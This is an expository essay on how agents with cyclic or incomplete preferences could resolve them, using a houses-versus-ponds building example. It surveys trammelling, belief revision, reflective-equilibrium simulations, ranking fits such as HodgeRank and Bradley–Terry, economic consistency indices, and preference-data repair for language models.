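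The protection also depends on accurate forecasts. If 90% of the sites turn out to have eight houses and a pond, accepting both switches cuts the average number of ponds from 0.9 to 0.1. A pond partner who had expected an even split would have agreed to this by mistake. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes the partners share beliefs about future offers, and that partners with different beliefs might find no agreement they both want.

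Another difficulty is that some changes can't be undone. One critic made this point with cases of life and death, but it also applies to ponds. The pond partner lets the firm destroy ponds at some sites in exchange for new ones at others. If a new pond is no substitute for an old one, the partner gains nothing in return and has no reason to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell also note that the agents in their set-up, oddly, ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement. They suggest that this makes sense if someone else, such as a designer, chooses the agent's preferences in advance, or if evolution or AI training shapes them.

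### Do choices gradually fill the gaps?

An agent that plans ahead can avoid the loss without an agreement. Under Petersen's rule, an agent sets aside dominated plans and never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. A firm following this rule would compare whole policies at the start and rule out refusing both switches, because accepting both gives more houses and just as many ponds. Every other policy in the table remains open, including always building ten houses. The firm could keep its gap and its strict preferences and still never build a pond, so in this example the gap protects ponds less than the partner's veto did.

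Petersen also considers whether an agent that starts with gaps in its preferences will gradually lose them, a process he calls trammelling. Each option the agent turns down might rule out others later, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argues that this doesn't happen when the agent can foresee the possible choices or assign them probabilities, because it then only carries out a plan that it was free to reject. He also proves that the agent stays as free as before to choose among the outcomes that were initially acceptable if unforeseen choices lead only to outcomes it already knew about.

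New outcomes can reduce that freedom. If the developer has turned down Y to keep X and then receives an unexpected offer of eight houses and a pond, she must refuse it because she could have had Y. She now acts as if she preferred X to the new plan, although she does not. If she had instead given up X for eight houses and a pond, she would have to refuse an unexpected offer of nine houses without a pond. Trammelling can therefore work against ponds or in their favour, depending on what she chose earlier, and the rule has no built-in tendency to sacrifice the smaller concern.

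Petersen shows that trammelling is limited when an agent's options fall into separate groups and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. A simple version of Thornley's shutdown proposal has this structure, since the AI system ranks the outcomes where someone presses the shutdown button, and ranks those where nobody does, but never ranks one kind against the other.

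The developer's options don't divide up like this. She can compare X with Z and Z with Y, but not X with Y. The same is true of anyone who won't put a price on a pond but would rather have one if it were free. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't cover the most natural form of a small concern. He also leaves out cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events, and he describes his argument about foreseeable choices as conceptual rather than formal.

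Wentworth was not persuaded, and suggested in the discussion below the article that an agent with gaps in its preferences would commit to more complete ones whenever a group of subagents with the same preferences would agree to. He said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen answered that his theorems rule out such a gain, because an agent that follows his rule can't foreseeably do better by its own preferences. He is right about agents that plan ahead in the way his theorems assume. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger for a short-sighted agent whose preferences are set by a far-sighted designer. The designer can improve the agent's results by filling the gaps, and whether the agent then builds ponds depends on the weight the designer picks.

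## Does the order of events decide which preference gives way?

A designer who fills the gaps in an agent's preferences chooses the weights, but if an agent has to resolve a cycle by itself, the process may be path-dependent, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different results depending on the order of events. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) attributes a similar idea to the political scientist Paul Pierson, in whose work early events determine which of several possible equilibria is reached. For an agent with cyclic preferences, the equilibria are the consistent rankings it could adopt, and the events are the trades it makes or the comparisons it considers.

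### Judging one pair at a time

In the simplest procedure, the agent considers its preferences one by one and keeps each unless it would complete a cycle with those it has already kept. Suppose the agent in the building example starts with Pond ≻ Full and then considers Full ≻ Cheap. It keeps both, and by Transitivity they imply Pond ≻ Cheap, so it has to reject Cheap ≻ Pond. If there is only one cycle, the agent always rejects the preference in that cycle that it considers last.

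The three preferences can arrive in six orders, and each comes last in two of them. If the order is random, the agent loses Pond ≻ Full one time in three. It spares the pond only one time in three, because it builds Full when Pond ≻ Full comes last and Cheap when Full ≻ Cheap comes last. The strength of a preference makes no difference, so the agent is as likely to lose Pond ≻ Full as either of the others, even though it is by far the strongest.

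A preference that conflicts with more of the others is more likely to be lost. Suppose there is a second cheap plan, Budget, which the agent also ranks below Full and above Pond, and the agent never compares the two cheap plans. It now has five preferences and two cycles, and Pond ≻ Full belongs to both cycles. If that preference arrives first or second, the agent keeps it. If it arrives third, the two earlier preferences have a one-in-three chance of ruling it out. If it arrives fourth or fifth, the earlier preferences always rule it out. Across all possible orders, the agent loses Pond ≻ Full 7 times in 15, and each of the other four preferences 4 times in 15.

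The agent could instead start with its strongest preference and work down, as the ranked pairs voting method does with majorities. In a cycle of three, it then keeps the two strongest preferences and drops the one with the smallest margin. In the building example this is Cheap ≻ Pond, so the pond survives. But if Pond ≻ Full had the smallest margin, the agent would drop it every time instead of one time in three. The order of arrival no longer matters with this method, but the agent must be able to measure the strength of its preferences and know all of them before it starts. The same is true if it looks for the consistent ranking closest to its original preferences, and that search can take a lot of computation when many cycles overlap.

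### Blaming the last trade

An agent might notice its inconsistency only when a trade brings it back to a plan it had paid to leave. It could conclude that the last trade was the mistake and reverse the preference behind it. The preference it reverses would then depend on the plan it started with.

| Starting plan | Trades | Preference the agent reverses | What it then builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap → Full → Pond → Cheap | Cheap ≻ Pond | Pond |
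| Full | Full → Pond → Cheap → Full | Full ≻ Cheap | Cheap |
| Pond | Pond → Cheap → Full → Pond | Pond ≻ Full | Full |

An agent that starts with Pond reverses its strongest preference and destroys a pond that its original plan would have spared. The final plans are the same as under the rule of never returning to an abandoned plan. But that rule left the agent's preferences unchanged, whereas this one changes how the agent will choose between the same plans in future. The agent might still care about ponds and have decided only that this pond isn't worth an extra 1 in cost.

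The agent needed all three trades to complete the loop, so there is no good reason to blame the last one in particular. If the agent that started with Cheap blamed its first trade instead, it would reverse Full ≻ Cheap and build Cheap.

### Agendas and path independence

A committee's majority preferences can form the same cycle as the agent's, even if no member's preferences do. Suppose three partners vote on the building plans. One ranks them Pond, Full, Cheap; another Full, Cheap, Pond; and the third Cheap, Pond, Full. Two of the three prefer Pond to Full, two prefer Full to Cheap, and two prefer Cheap to Pond. If the chair puts two plans to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining plan, that last plan always wins. A chair who wants to spare the pond can start with Full against Cheap. Full wins and then loses to Pond, and the partners never vote on Cheap against Pond, which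 Cheap would have won.

In 1973 the economist Charles Plott proposed a condition, path independence, that rules out such effects. It requires that if someone divides the options into groups, chooses from each group and then chooses among the winners, the result is the same as choosing from all the options at once. If C(S) stands for what the person chooses from a set S, then for any sets A and B,

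C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

The committee's procedure violates path independence. All three repaired rankings satisfy it, because the top-ranked plan wins every vote it is in. Path independence therefore gives the agent a reason to break the cycle, but no reason to break it at one point rather than another.

The condition doesn't require a complete ranking either. Suppose someone has several rankings without ties and shortlists every plan that comes first on at least one of them. However she divides the plans into groups, she gets the same final shortlist, because a plan that comes first overall on some ranking also comes first in its own group. She can therefore avoid the influence of the agenda without completing her preferences, but an agent that acts on strictly cyclic preferences in pairwise choices can't.

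### What a theory of revision leaves open

In the 1990s, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson extended logicians' formal theories of belief change to preferences. He modelled four kinds of change: acquiring a preference, ceasing to hold one, adding an option and removing an option. The first is called revision. A revision operator takes an agent's existing preferences and a new one, and returns a consistent set that includes the new preference and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original set.

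Suppose an agent ranks Pond ≻ Full ≻ Cheap and then comes to prefer Cheap to Pond. It could move Cheap to the top, which gives Cheap ≻ Pond ≻ Full, or move Pond to the bottom, which gives Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond. The first move also reverses the preference for Full over Cheap, and the second also reverses the preference for Pond over Full. Since each reverses one additional preference, the requirement of minimal change doesn't decide between them. The operator needs more information to produce one answer, and Hansson's model lets the user provide it by specifying which options should be moved more readily than the rest.

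In such theories the new preference always survives, whereas an agent that rejects whatever would complete a cycle gives up the new preference. If the three preferences in the building example arrive one at a time and the agent revises after each, only the last is sure to survive. Someone who knows the order of events therefore can't predict the result without knowing whether the agent favours its earlier or later judgements.

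The theory of belief revision has a more general way to represent priorities. Peter Gärdenfors showed that an agent satisfies certain axioms for changing beliefs exactly when its beliefs have an order of "entrenchment" and it gives up the less entrenched ones first. The axioms don't determine that order. If an agent gives up Pond ≻ Full and keeps Full ≻ Cheap, an observer could infer that the second preference was more entrenched, but this only redescribes the choice, and predicting it would require knowing the order beforehand.

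### Simulations of reflection

Reflective equilibrium is a method philosophers use to develop consistent views, especially in ethics. A person starts with judgements about a subject, looks for principles that account for them, and adjusts both until they fit together. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model of this process.

The agent in the model starts with commitments, which are sentences it accepts and may conflict with each other. It chooses the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats until nothing changes. The score is a weighted sum of how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory implies from few principles, and how closely the commitments match the original ones. No step lowers the score and there are finitely many possible states,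 so the process always ends. When several choices tie, the agent picks one at random.

In one example, the agent starts with five consistent commitments, numbered 3 to 7. One principle implies 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6. A rival principle implies 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. The two fit the commitments equally well, so the agent's random choices determine whether it ends up accepting 4 and denying 6 or the reverse. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe in detail, the agent settles on the rival principle. It also drops commitment 3, which is compatible with that principle, because keeping it would require another principle, which would make the theory less simple.

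In another example, the agent accepts 3, 4 and 5 and the rival principle, which contradicts 4. The best-scoring state drops the rival principle, because the other principle accounts for all three remaining commitments. Here the score determines which conflicting commitment should go. But the result depends on weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose themselves (0.35 for account, 0.55 for simplicity and scope, and 0.10 for faithfulness). They leave open how anyone applying the method should set these weights.

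The three ways of repairing the cycle in the building example would tie in this model, because each pair of preferences implies the denial of the third and the score depends only on how many sentences of each kind there are. The model treats all commitments as equally strong, although Beisbart and colleagues say it would be straightforward to give them different weights.

Ties are common in larger tests too. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran four versions of the model with many different starting commitments and weights. In 58% of the set-ups, there was more than one best state (chapter *General Ensemble Properties*). That figure doesn't measure how often the process reaches different best states. But under three settings of the weights that produced especially many ties, one version reached an average of seven or eight end points from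 the same start. Versions that could revise the position on only one sentence at a time seemed to involve more random choices, but many of the resulting paths ended in the same place. Giving more weight to the original commitments brought the best states closer together. The results depended so much on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which version performs best.

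Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, studied a process more like judging preferences as they arrive. Their agents consider cases one at a time and sort them into those that fit a principle and those that don't. If an intuition about a new case conflicts with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case or change the principle, but it can't reverse an earlier verdict.

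To ensure that every agent reached an equilibrium, Baumgaertner and Lassiter banned agents from reversing verdicts. Groups of ten usually ended up with nearly ten different equilibria unless the agents had a lot in common. They reliably reached only a few when the agents had the same starting principle, usual way of resolving conflicts, ranking of features by importance, number of intuitions and order of cases. Agents diverged more when they considered the cases in different orders or had more intuitions, because each intuition gave an agent another chance to change its principle. The ban on reversals probably makes the model more path-dependent than real reflection.

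Communication can reduce the spread. *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium* describes a model in which agents also respond to other agents' earlier verdicts. The results suggest that agents with more connections to each other are more likely to agree on one equilibrium, though even a fully connected group may not.

### From beliefs to preferences

The basic mechanism applies to preferences as well as beliefs. An agent that resolves conflicts one at a time and treats each result as settled can reach different rankings from the same preferences, depending on the order. The proof that Beisbart and colleagues' process always ends would also hold for an agent revising its preferences, if the agent had finitely many possible states and every change raised its score. The percentages don't carry over, because they depend on the weights and on which sentences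 imply which others.

The methods that reduced the spread in the simulations only partly help an agent with a cycle. If it always considered its preferences in the same order, it would always reach the same ranking, but a different order could have led to a different ranking. Giving more weight to its original preferences would discourage it from changing more of them than necessary, but this wouldn't decide between the three repairs in the building example, because each changes just one preference.

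Beliefs also differ from preferences in how an agent can correct for an unlucky order of events. If two ways of reasoning lead someone to opposite conclusions about whether it is raining, she can look out of the window. An agent that would rank Pond above Cheap after one series of judgements and below it after another can check the prices and the state of the pond. But if it had those facts right all along, checking them won't settle which ranking to keep.

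## What happens to weak preferences when a utility function is fitted to inconsistent choices?

An agent can resolve all its inconsistent preferences together, rather than one conflict at a time, by looking for the utility function that departs from them least. A researcher could do the same with a record of the agent's choices. The result is always consistent, and which preferences it discards depends on how the agent or researcher measures departures.

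### Four ways to fit one cycle

Suppose another agent has the same cycle as in the building example, Pond ≻ Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond, but with different margins. It would pay up to 1 to move from Full to Pond, up to 2 to move from Cheap to Full, and up to 6 to move from Pond to Cheap. The preference for Pond over Full, which protects the pond, is now the weakest of the three.

The simplest method finds a ranking that reverses the fewest preferences. Computer scientists call the reversed preferences a minimum feedback arc set, meaning the smallest set whose removal leaves no cycle. The three one-step repairs tie again because this method ignores the margins.

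The fitter can break the tie by minimising the total margin of the preferences it reverses. The margins are 1 for Pond ≻ Full, 2 for Full ≻ Cheap and 6 for Cheap ≻ Pond, so it reverses Pond ≻ Full and the resulting order is Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond.

Least squares, the third method, tries to match the margins themselves. It chooses the utilities that minimise

(u(Pond) − u(Full) − 1)² + (u(Full) − u(Cheap) − 2)² + (u(Cheap) − u(Pond) − 6)².

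The three utility differences around the cycle must add up to 0, but the margins add up to 9. Least squares subtracts 3 from each margin, because an even split gives the smallest sum of squares, and this leaves −2, −1 and 3. The two negative numbers are reversed preferences, so the new ranking is Cheap ≻ Full ≻ Pond. In a cycle of three, least squares keeps a preference only if its margin is above the average. It therefore reverses both Pond ≻ Full and Full ≻ Cheap, although reversing Pond ≻ Full alone would have broken the cycle.

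Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed this method, HodgeRank, to rank things like films from incomplete ratings (*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, 2008). It splits the margins into a part that a set of scores can explain and a cyclic part that no scores can. In this example the cyclic part is 3 for each pair, which accounts for 27 of the 41 units of squared margin. Jiang and colleagues treat a large cyclic part as a warning that the data may have no reasonable overall ranking. They also note that cycles often involve only closely ranked items. A group of gourmets might have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet agree that everything in the second group is better than everything in the first.

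They also consider minimising the absolute sizes of the errors instead of their squares, which makes the fit less sensitive to outliers. For this cycle, that version doesn't determine which option ranks first, because any way of taking a total of 9 off the three margins produces the same total error. Taking it all from Pond ≻ Full puts Full first, from Full ≻ Cheap puts Cheap first, and from Cheap ≻ Pond puts Pond first.

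The fourth method allows for randomness in the agent's choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an agent chooses X over Y is

1 / (1 + e^−(u(X) − u(Y))),

and the fitter looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose the margins of 1, 2 and 6 are the logarithms of the odds of each choice. The agent then picks Pond over Full 73% of the time, Full over Cheap 88% of the time and Cheap over Pond 99.8% of the time. If it faces each pair 100 times, Full wins about 115 choices, Cheap 112 and Pond 73. When all pairs come up equally often, the fitted utilities follow the number of wins, and here they are about 0.57 for Full, 0.52 for Cheap and 0 for Pond. Cheap loses its lead because a margin of 6 is hardly different from a margin of 4 once both are frequencies, 99.8% and 98.2%.

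| Method | New ranking | What the agent builds |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | Three rankings tie | Any of the three |
| Smallest total margin reversed | Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond | Full |
| Least squares | Cheap ≻ Full ≻ Pond | Cheap |
| Bradley–Terry | Full ≻ Cheap ≻ Pond | Full |

All three methods that use the margins reverse the preference for Pond over Full because it is weak, but they don't all rank the same plan first. In the original building example, where Pond ≻ Full is by far the strongest preference, all three would put Pond first.

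A weak preference can also survive if the agent makes that comparison often enough. Jiang and colleagues let the fitter weight each pair by the number of times someone has compared it. If this agent compared Pond with Full ten times as often as the other pairs, least squares would reduce that margin by only about 0.4 and each of the others by about 4.3. The ranking would be Cheap ≻ Pond ≻ Full, which keeps the preference for Pond over Full, though the agent would still build Cheap.

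### When the units decide

It may not be obvious which preference is the weak one. *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studies how a group could agree on rates of exchange between environmental harms. In its example, the median voter on each question thinks that clearing a unit of forest is as bad as using 200 gallons of gasoline, that using a gallon of gasoline is as bad as creating 2 bags of trash, and that clearing the forest is as bad as creating 300 bags of trash. These rates are inconsistent because the first two imply that clearing the forest is as bad as creating 400 bags of trash.

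One rule chooses the consistent rates with the smallest total difference from the voters' answers. It keeps the 200 and the 300 and cuts the 2 to 1.5, because changes to small numbers add little to the total. If the voters had measured forest in units 10,000 times smaller, the two forest rates would have been 0.02 and 0.03. The rule would then have kept the 2 and cut the 0.02 to 0.015, even though the voters' opinions were the same.

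Conitzer and colleagues prefer a rule that measures differences between the logarithms of the rates, and prove that changing the units doesn't affect it. In this example, however, the rule produces a tie, because changing any of the three median rates by a given proportion adds the same amount to the total. Adjusting any one of them could therefore remove the whole discrepancy.

### Repairing larger sets of preferences

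The pseudonymous writer niplav attempted a general treatment in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024), which represents preferences as arrows between options and examines three algorithms.

- EGEDmin compares the agent's preferences with every ranking without ties, and returns all the rankings it can reach by adding and removing the fewest arrows.
- The stepwise algorithm removes a minimum feedback arc set and then fills the gaps in every way that creates no new cycle. It does this for each such set.
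- HodgeResolve uses least squares with every margin set to 1.

niplav proves that EGEDmin and the stepwise algorithm always return the same rankings. All rankings of the same options without ties have the same number of arrows, so removing one more arrow always means adding one more. This also answers a question that niplav raised in an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, about whether adding a preference is a larger change than removing one. It makes no difference to EGEDmin. As long as both have some cost, the same rankings come out best.

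The study compares the algorithms on several criteria.

| Criterion | EGEDmin and stepwise | HodgeResolve |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent preferences unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Runs quickly with many options | No known fast method | Yes |
| Returns a single ranking | No | Yes, if it may contain ties |
| Keeps every consistent part of the preferences | No | No |
| Keeps one group of options above another if the agent prefers everything in the first to everything in the second | Yes | Conjectured |

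Ties become more common as the number of options grows. Across all possible patterns of preferences, EGEDmin returns an average of 2.6 rankings for three options and 9.4 for five. The share of patterns with a unique repair falls from 28% to 10%. These figures weight all patterns equally, including those with many gaps, so a real agent's preferences might produce fewer ties.

An agent might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but inconsistent preferences about food in general. It would presumably want to keep the consistent parts. In random samples with seven options, EGEDmin preserved the largest consistent groups about 93% of the time and HodgeResolve 83%. With ten options, HodgeResolve preserved them 70% of the time.

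No algorithm can preserve all of these groups and also return a manageable number of rankings. niplav's proof uses a stack of three-way cycles in which the agent prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. A largest consistent group contains one preference from each cycle, so ten cycles give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, groups. A ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the groups. An algorithm would need at least 58 rankings to preserve every group in at least one of them. That number grows exponentially with the number of cycles, so no algorithm that lists its rankings could preserve every group quickly.

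Fitting all preferences together doesn't always remove the effects of order. In one of niplav's examples, an agent's set of options changes twice. If the agent repairs its preferences with HodgeRank after each change, it ends up with a slight preference between two options. If it waits until both changes are over, it ends up indifferent between them. The slight preference exists only because the early repair filled in a missing preference by comparing both options with a third, which then disappeared.

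niplav found no satisfactory method for preferences over lotteries. Putting a margin on each arrow between outcomes works only if preferences over lotteries follow from preferences over outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers Pond to Full, but prefers a 60% chance of Full and a 40% chance of Pond to the reverse. The first preference requires a positive margin for Pond over Full and the second a negative one. The Allais paradox creates a similar difficulty. An arbitrary relation over all lotteries could represent any such pattern, but it might have no finite description, and niplav could not find a way to repair one.

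### How economists measure inconsistency

Economists face the same problem when they fit utility functions to purchases. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, she reveals a strict preference. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function, apart from trivial ones that rate all baskets equally, fits a finite set of purchases if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle with a strict step. This condition is much like Suzumura's condition for preferences. Afriat's theorem doesn't measure how inconsistent a shopper is, so economists have devised several indices that do. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares them. One of them, the minimum cost index, is close to the method of reversing the smallest total margin.

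To compute Afriat's index, an economist shrinks every budget by the same percentage until the preference cycles disappear. Suppose a shopper buys basket A for $100 when basket B would have cost $98, and later buys B for $100 when A would have cost $80. If the economist counts just under 98% of each budget, her first purchase no longer reveals a preference for A over B, and the cycle is gone. The index is therefore 0.98. This discards the comparison with the smaller margin, but also every other comparison with a margin below 2%, including any that didn't conflict with any other choice. Hal Varian proposed an index that avoids this by adjusting each budget separately.

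If B had also cost exactly $100 when the shopper bought A, the comparison would have had no margin, and even the smallest reduction in the budget would have removed the cycle. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that Afriat's index can then equal 1, its value for consistent choices, even though the choices are inconsistent.

The Houtman–Maks index ignores margins and is based on the largest set of choices that some utility function can fit. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for surveys where there is no natural point to shrink a budget towards, because the index doesn't involve shrinking one. In the building example, a utility function can fit any two of the three choices, so the index produces the same three-way tie as counting reversals.

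The swaps index, introduced by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester in 2015, scores every possible ranking of the options. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) explains that, for each choice, the index counts the available options that a ranking places above the chosen one, and weights that count by how often the choice occurs. The best ranking has the lowest total. Suppose an agent chooses Pond over Full in 20% of its choices, Full over Cheap in 30% and Cheap over Pond in 50%. The best ranking reverses the preference for Pond over Full because the agent uses it least often, however strongly the agent holds it.

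A choice from all three plans can also determine which ranking has the lowest total. If each pair comes up once and the agent then picks Pond from the full list, Pond ≻ Full ≻ Cheap has a total of 1 and every other ranking has at least 2. The index is less suitable for agents whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), it is largely insensitive to violations of transitivity in choice probabilities.

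Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, prove that the Houtman–Maks and Varian indices each equal the smallest error that any utility function in a broad class can achieve when fitted to the choices, with error measured differently for each index. The Houtman–Maks error depends on which choices the function fails to fit, and the Varian error depends on how much the economist must adjust the budgets to reconcile the choices with the function.

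Researchers usually fit a narrower family of functions. Halevy and colleagues show how to divide the resulting error into a part caused by inconsistent choices and a part caused by the limits of the family. If the family has no term for ponds, the fitted function gives ponds no weight, even if the agent cares about them and chooses consistently.

The measure of error also affects how well a fitted function predicts new choices. Halevy and colleagues asked 203 people to choose portfolios, then fitted two utility functions to each person's choices, one using Varian's budget adjustments and the other using least squares on the distance between the chosen and predicted portfolios. They then offered each person pairs of portfolios that the two functions ranked differently. The budget method predicted about 54% of these choices, a modest advantage overall, and 62.5% among people whose fitted preferences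 involved some risk-seeking.

### Cleaning the data for a language model

AI developers often train models on comparisons between pairs of answers, and these comparisons can conflict. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose REPAIR, a method for removing the conflicts. It scores each answer by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons that include it. It then ranks the answers by score and generates a new, consistent set of comparisons from the ranking.

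Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on human judgements of summaries after reversing 10% of the labels at random to simulate errors. They trained copies of Llama-3 8B, a small language model, on the repaired and unrepaired data and evaluated them on 200 test cases.

| Training data | Agreement with human judgements | Groups of five summaries judged without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.3% | 81.1% |
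| Unrepaired | 70.3% | 91.9% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% |

Repairing the data made the model more consistent and barely changed its agreement with people. But most of the improvement in consistency came from training on the unrepaired data. Average agreement is also a poor guide to unusual preferences, because it would hardly change if a model lost a concern that affects one judgement in a hundred.

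REPAIR can't resolve the building example because each plan wins once and loses once, so all three score 0. It can also reverse a preference that belongs to no cycle. Suppose E beats A, A beats B, and B beats both C and D. These preferences are consistent, since the ranking E, A, B, C, D satisfies them all. But B has two wins from three comparisons and scores ⅓, while A has one win from two and scores 0, so REPAIR ranks B above A. Least squares would keep all four preferences because it takes account of how good each opponent is.

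### A small effect in many choices

All of these methods rank whole options. If the utility function instead scores options by their features, each choice involving a pond provides evidence about how much the agent values ponds in general. The fitted function can then preserve a weak preference about a feature much more reliably than a weak preference between two whole options.

Take the agent with margins of 1, 2 and 6 again, and suppose the fitter scores each plan as

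U = −cost + a × (sound materials) + b × (pond spared),

where the last two features are 1 if the plan has them and 0 if it doesn't. Pond costs 101, Full 100 and Cheap 90. Fitted to the three margins by least squares, a is 9 and b is −1. According to this function, the agent would pay to have a pond destroyed, although it preferred to spare the pond in the one comparison where materials made no difference.

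Now suppose the fitter also observes choices at other sites. Each is between two plans that are identical except that one spares a pond and costs 1 more. The agent always prefers the plan that spares the pond, by a margin of 1, which implies that a pond is worth 2. With n of these choices, the estimate becomes b = 2 − 9/(2n + 3).

| Extra choices | Estimated weight on ponds |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
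| 1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 1.96 |

The cycle influences the estimate less as evidence from elsewhere accumulates. Even with 100 extra choices, the fitted function ranks Cheap first at the original site, so the pond there is lost. But an agent maximizing that function would spare a pond anywhere else if doing so cost less than 1.96.

The same applies to effects that are too small to notice in any single choice. Suppose a pond adds 0.05 to an agent's margins, and random variation adds or subtracts about 1 each time. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.1, so the fitter can't distinguish the weight from zero. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.01, and the weight is clearly above zero. A small weight is consistent with everything else the agent wants, so the fitter can keep it, whereas it discards the weakest preference in a cycle.

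### Penalties on small weights

A fitter might still discard small weights on purpose. Statisticians often add a penalty for large weights, which keeps a model from treating accidental patterns in the data as real. Let w be the weight the fitter finally assigns to ponds, and suppose the data alone would give an estimate of 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, two common methods minimise

ridge: ½(w − 0.05)² + ½ × 0.1 × w²

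lasso: ½(w − 0.05)² + 0.1 × |w|.

The ridge solution is 0.05/1.1, or about 0.045. The lasso solution is exactly 0, because raising w above 0 increases the penalty more than it reduces the error.

| Estimate from the data | With ridge | With lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.9 |

Ridge shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so a weak term keeps its relative importance. Lasso subtracts the same amount from every weight and stops at zero. It shrinks the strong term less than ridge does and eliminates the weak one.

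The effect of lasso depends on whether the fitter averages or adds up the errors, and on the units used. These formulas average the errors, so the penalty stays just as important however much data there is. If the fitter added them up instead, lasso would leave a weight of 0.05 − 0.1/n after n comparisons, so the concern would keep a positive weight from the third comparison on. If the fitter instead measured ponds by area, with each pond counting as ten units, the weight per unit would be a tenth as large, and so would the penalty. Lasso would then leave a weight of 0.04 per pond.

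Many statisticians avoid dependence on units by rescaling each feature according to how much it varies in the data. This puts rare features at a disadvantage. With a penalty of 0.1, and assuming that ponds are unrelated to the other features, a pond weight would have to exceed 0.2 to be kept if half the plans had ponds, but about 1 if only 1% had them, even if the agent cared equally about ponds in both cases.

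### Preference or mistake?

All these methods treat whatever the utility function can't explain as error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choices alone can't justify this. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, since a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. This holds even if we know exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so observing more of its choices doesn't help.

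For example, the agent with margins of 1, 2 and 6 might care about ponds and make a mistake when it pays to move from Pond to Cheap, or it might be indifferent to ponds and make a mistake when it chooses Pond over Full. It might even want to destroy ponds and be bad at getting what it wants.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the stranger ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, or that it wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. And for any explanation that fits, there is another of nearly the same length in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner pursues the opposite of what it wants. Simplicity therefore can't be used to tell whether an agent cares about ponds or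 wants to destroy them.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complex than the useless explanations. The basic result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Fitting methods need such assumptions too. For example, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that an agent is more likely to choose what it prefers, and that large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

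Assumptions about an agent's mistakes can fail when the mistakes are systematic, and more data won't necessarily help. Suppose an agent values every pond at 2 but overlooks half of them. When it compares two plans that differ only in whether they spare a pond, it rates the sparing plan 2 higher if it notices the pond and no higher if it doesn't. Least squares would estimate a pond's value at 1, and more choices would only make that estimate more precise. A fitter who knew about the oversight could correct for it, but the choices alone would fit equally well with an agent that notices every pond and cares about only half of them.

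## Can inconsistent preferences judge their own repair?

If an agent's choices don't reveal which of its preferences are mistakes, the agent could still examine the possible repairs and pick the one it likes best, but it would have to judge them by the same preferences it is trying to repair.

### A cycle among the repairs

In the building example, the three repairs that reverse one preference lead the agent to build three different plans. Call them Pond-first, Full-first and Cheap-first, after the plan each puts at the top. Suppose the agent ranks the repairs by what it would build. It prefers Pond to Full, so it prefers Pond-first to Full-first. By the same reasoning,

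Pond-first ≻ Full-first ≻ Cheap-first ≻ Pond-first.

This is the original cycle again. Whichever repair the agent considers, it prefers another, so none of them is best by its own preferences. A therapist who sold repairs could take money from the agent repeatedly. If the agent were booked for Cheap-first, it would pay to switch to Full-first, then to Pond-first, then back to Cheap-first, for as long as the therapist put off the treatment.

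Counting how many of the agent's current preferences each repair keeps doesn't help it choose either, because the three repairs tie and its preferences among the plans don't break the tie. Anyone who expects an AI system's current preferences to guide how it changes them assumes that those preferences favour some change over the others.

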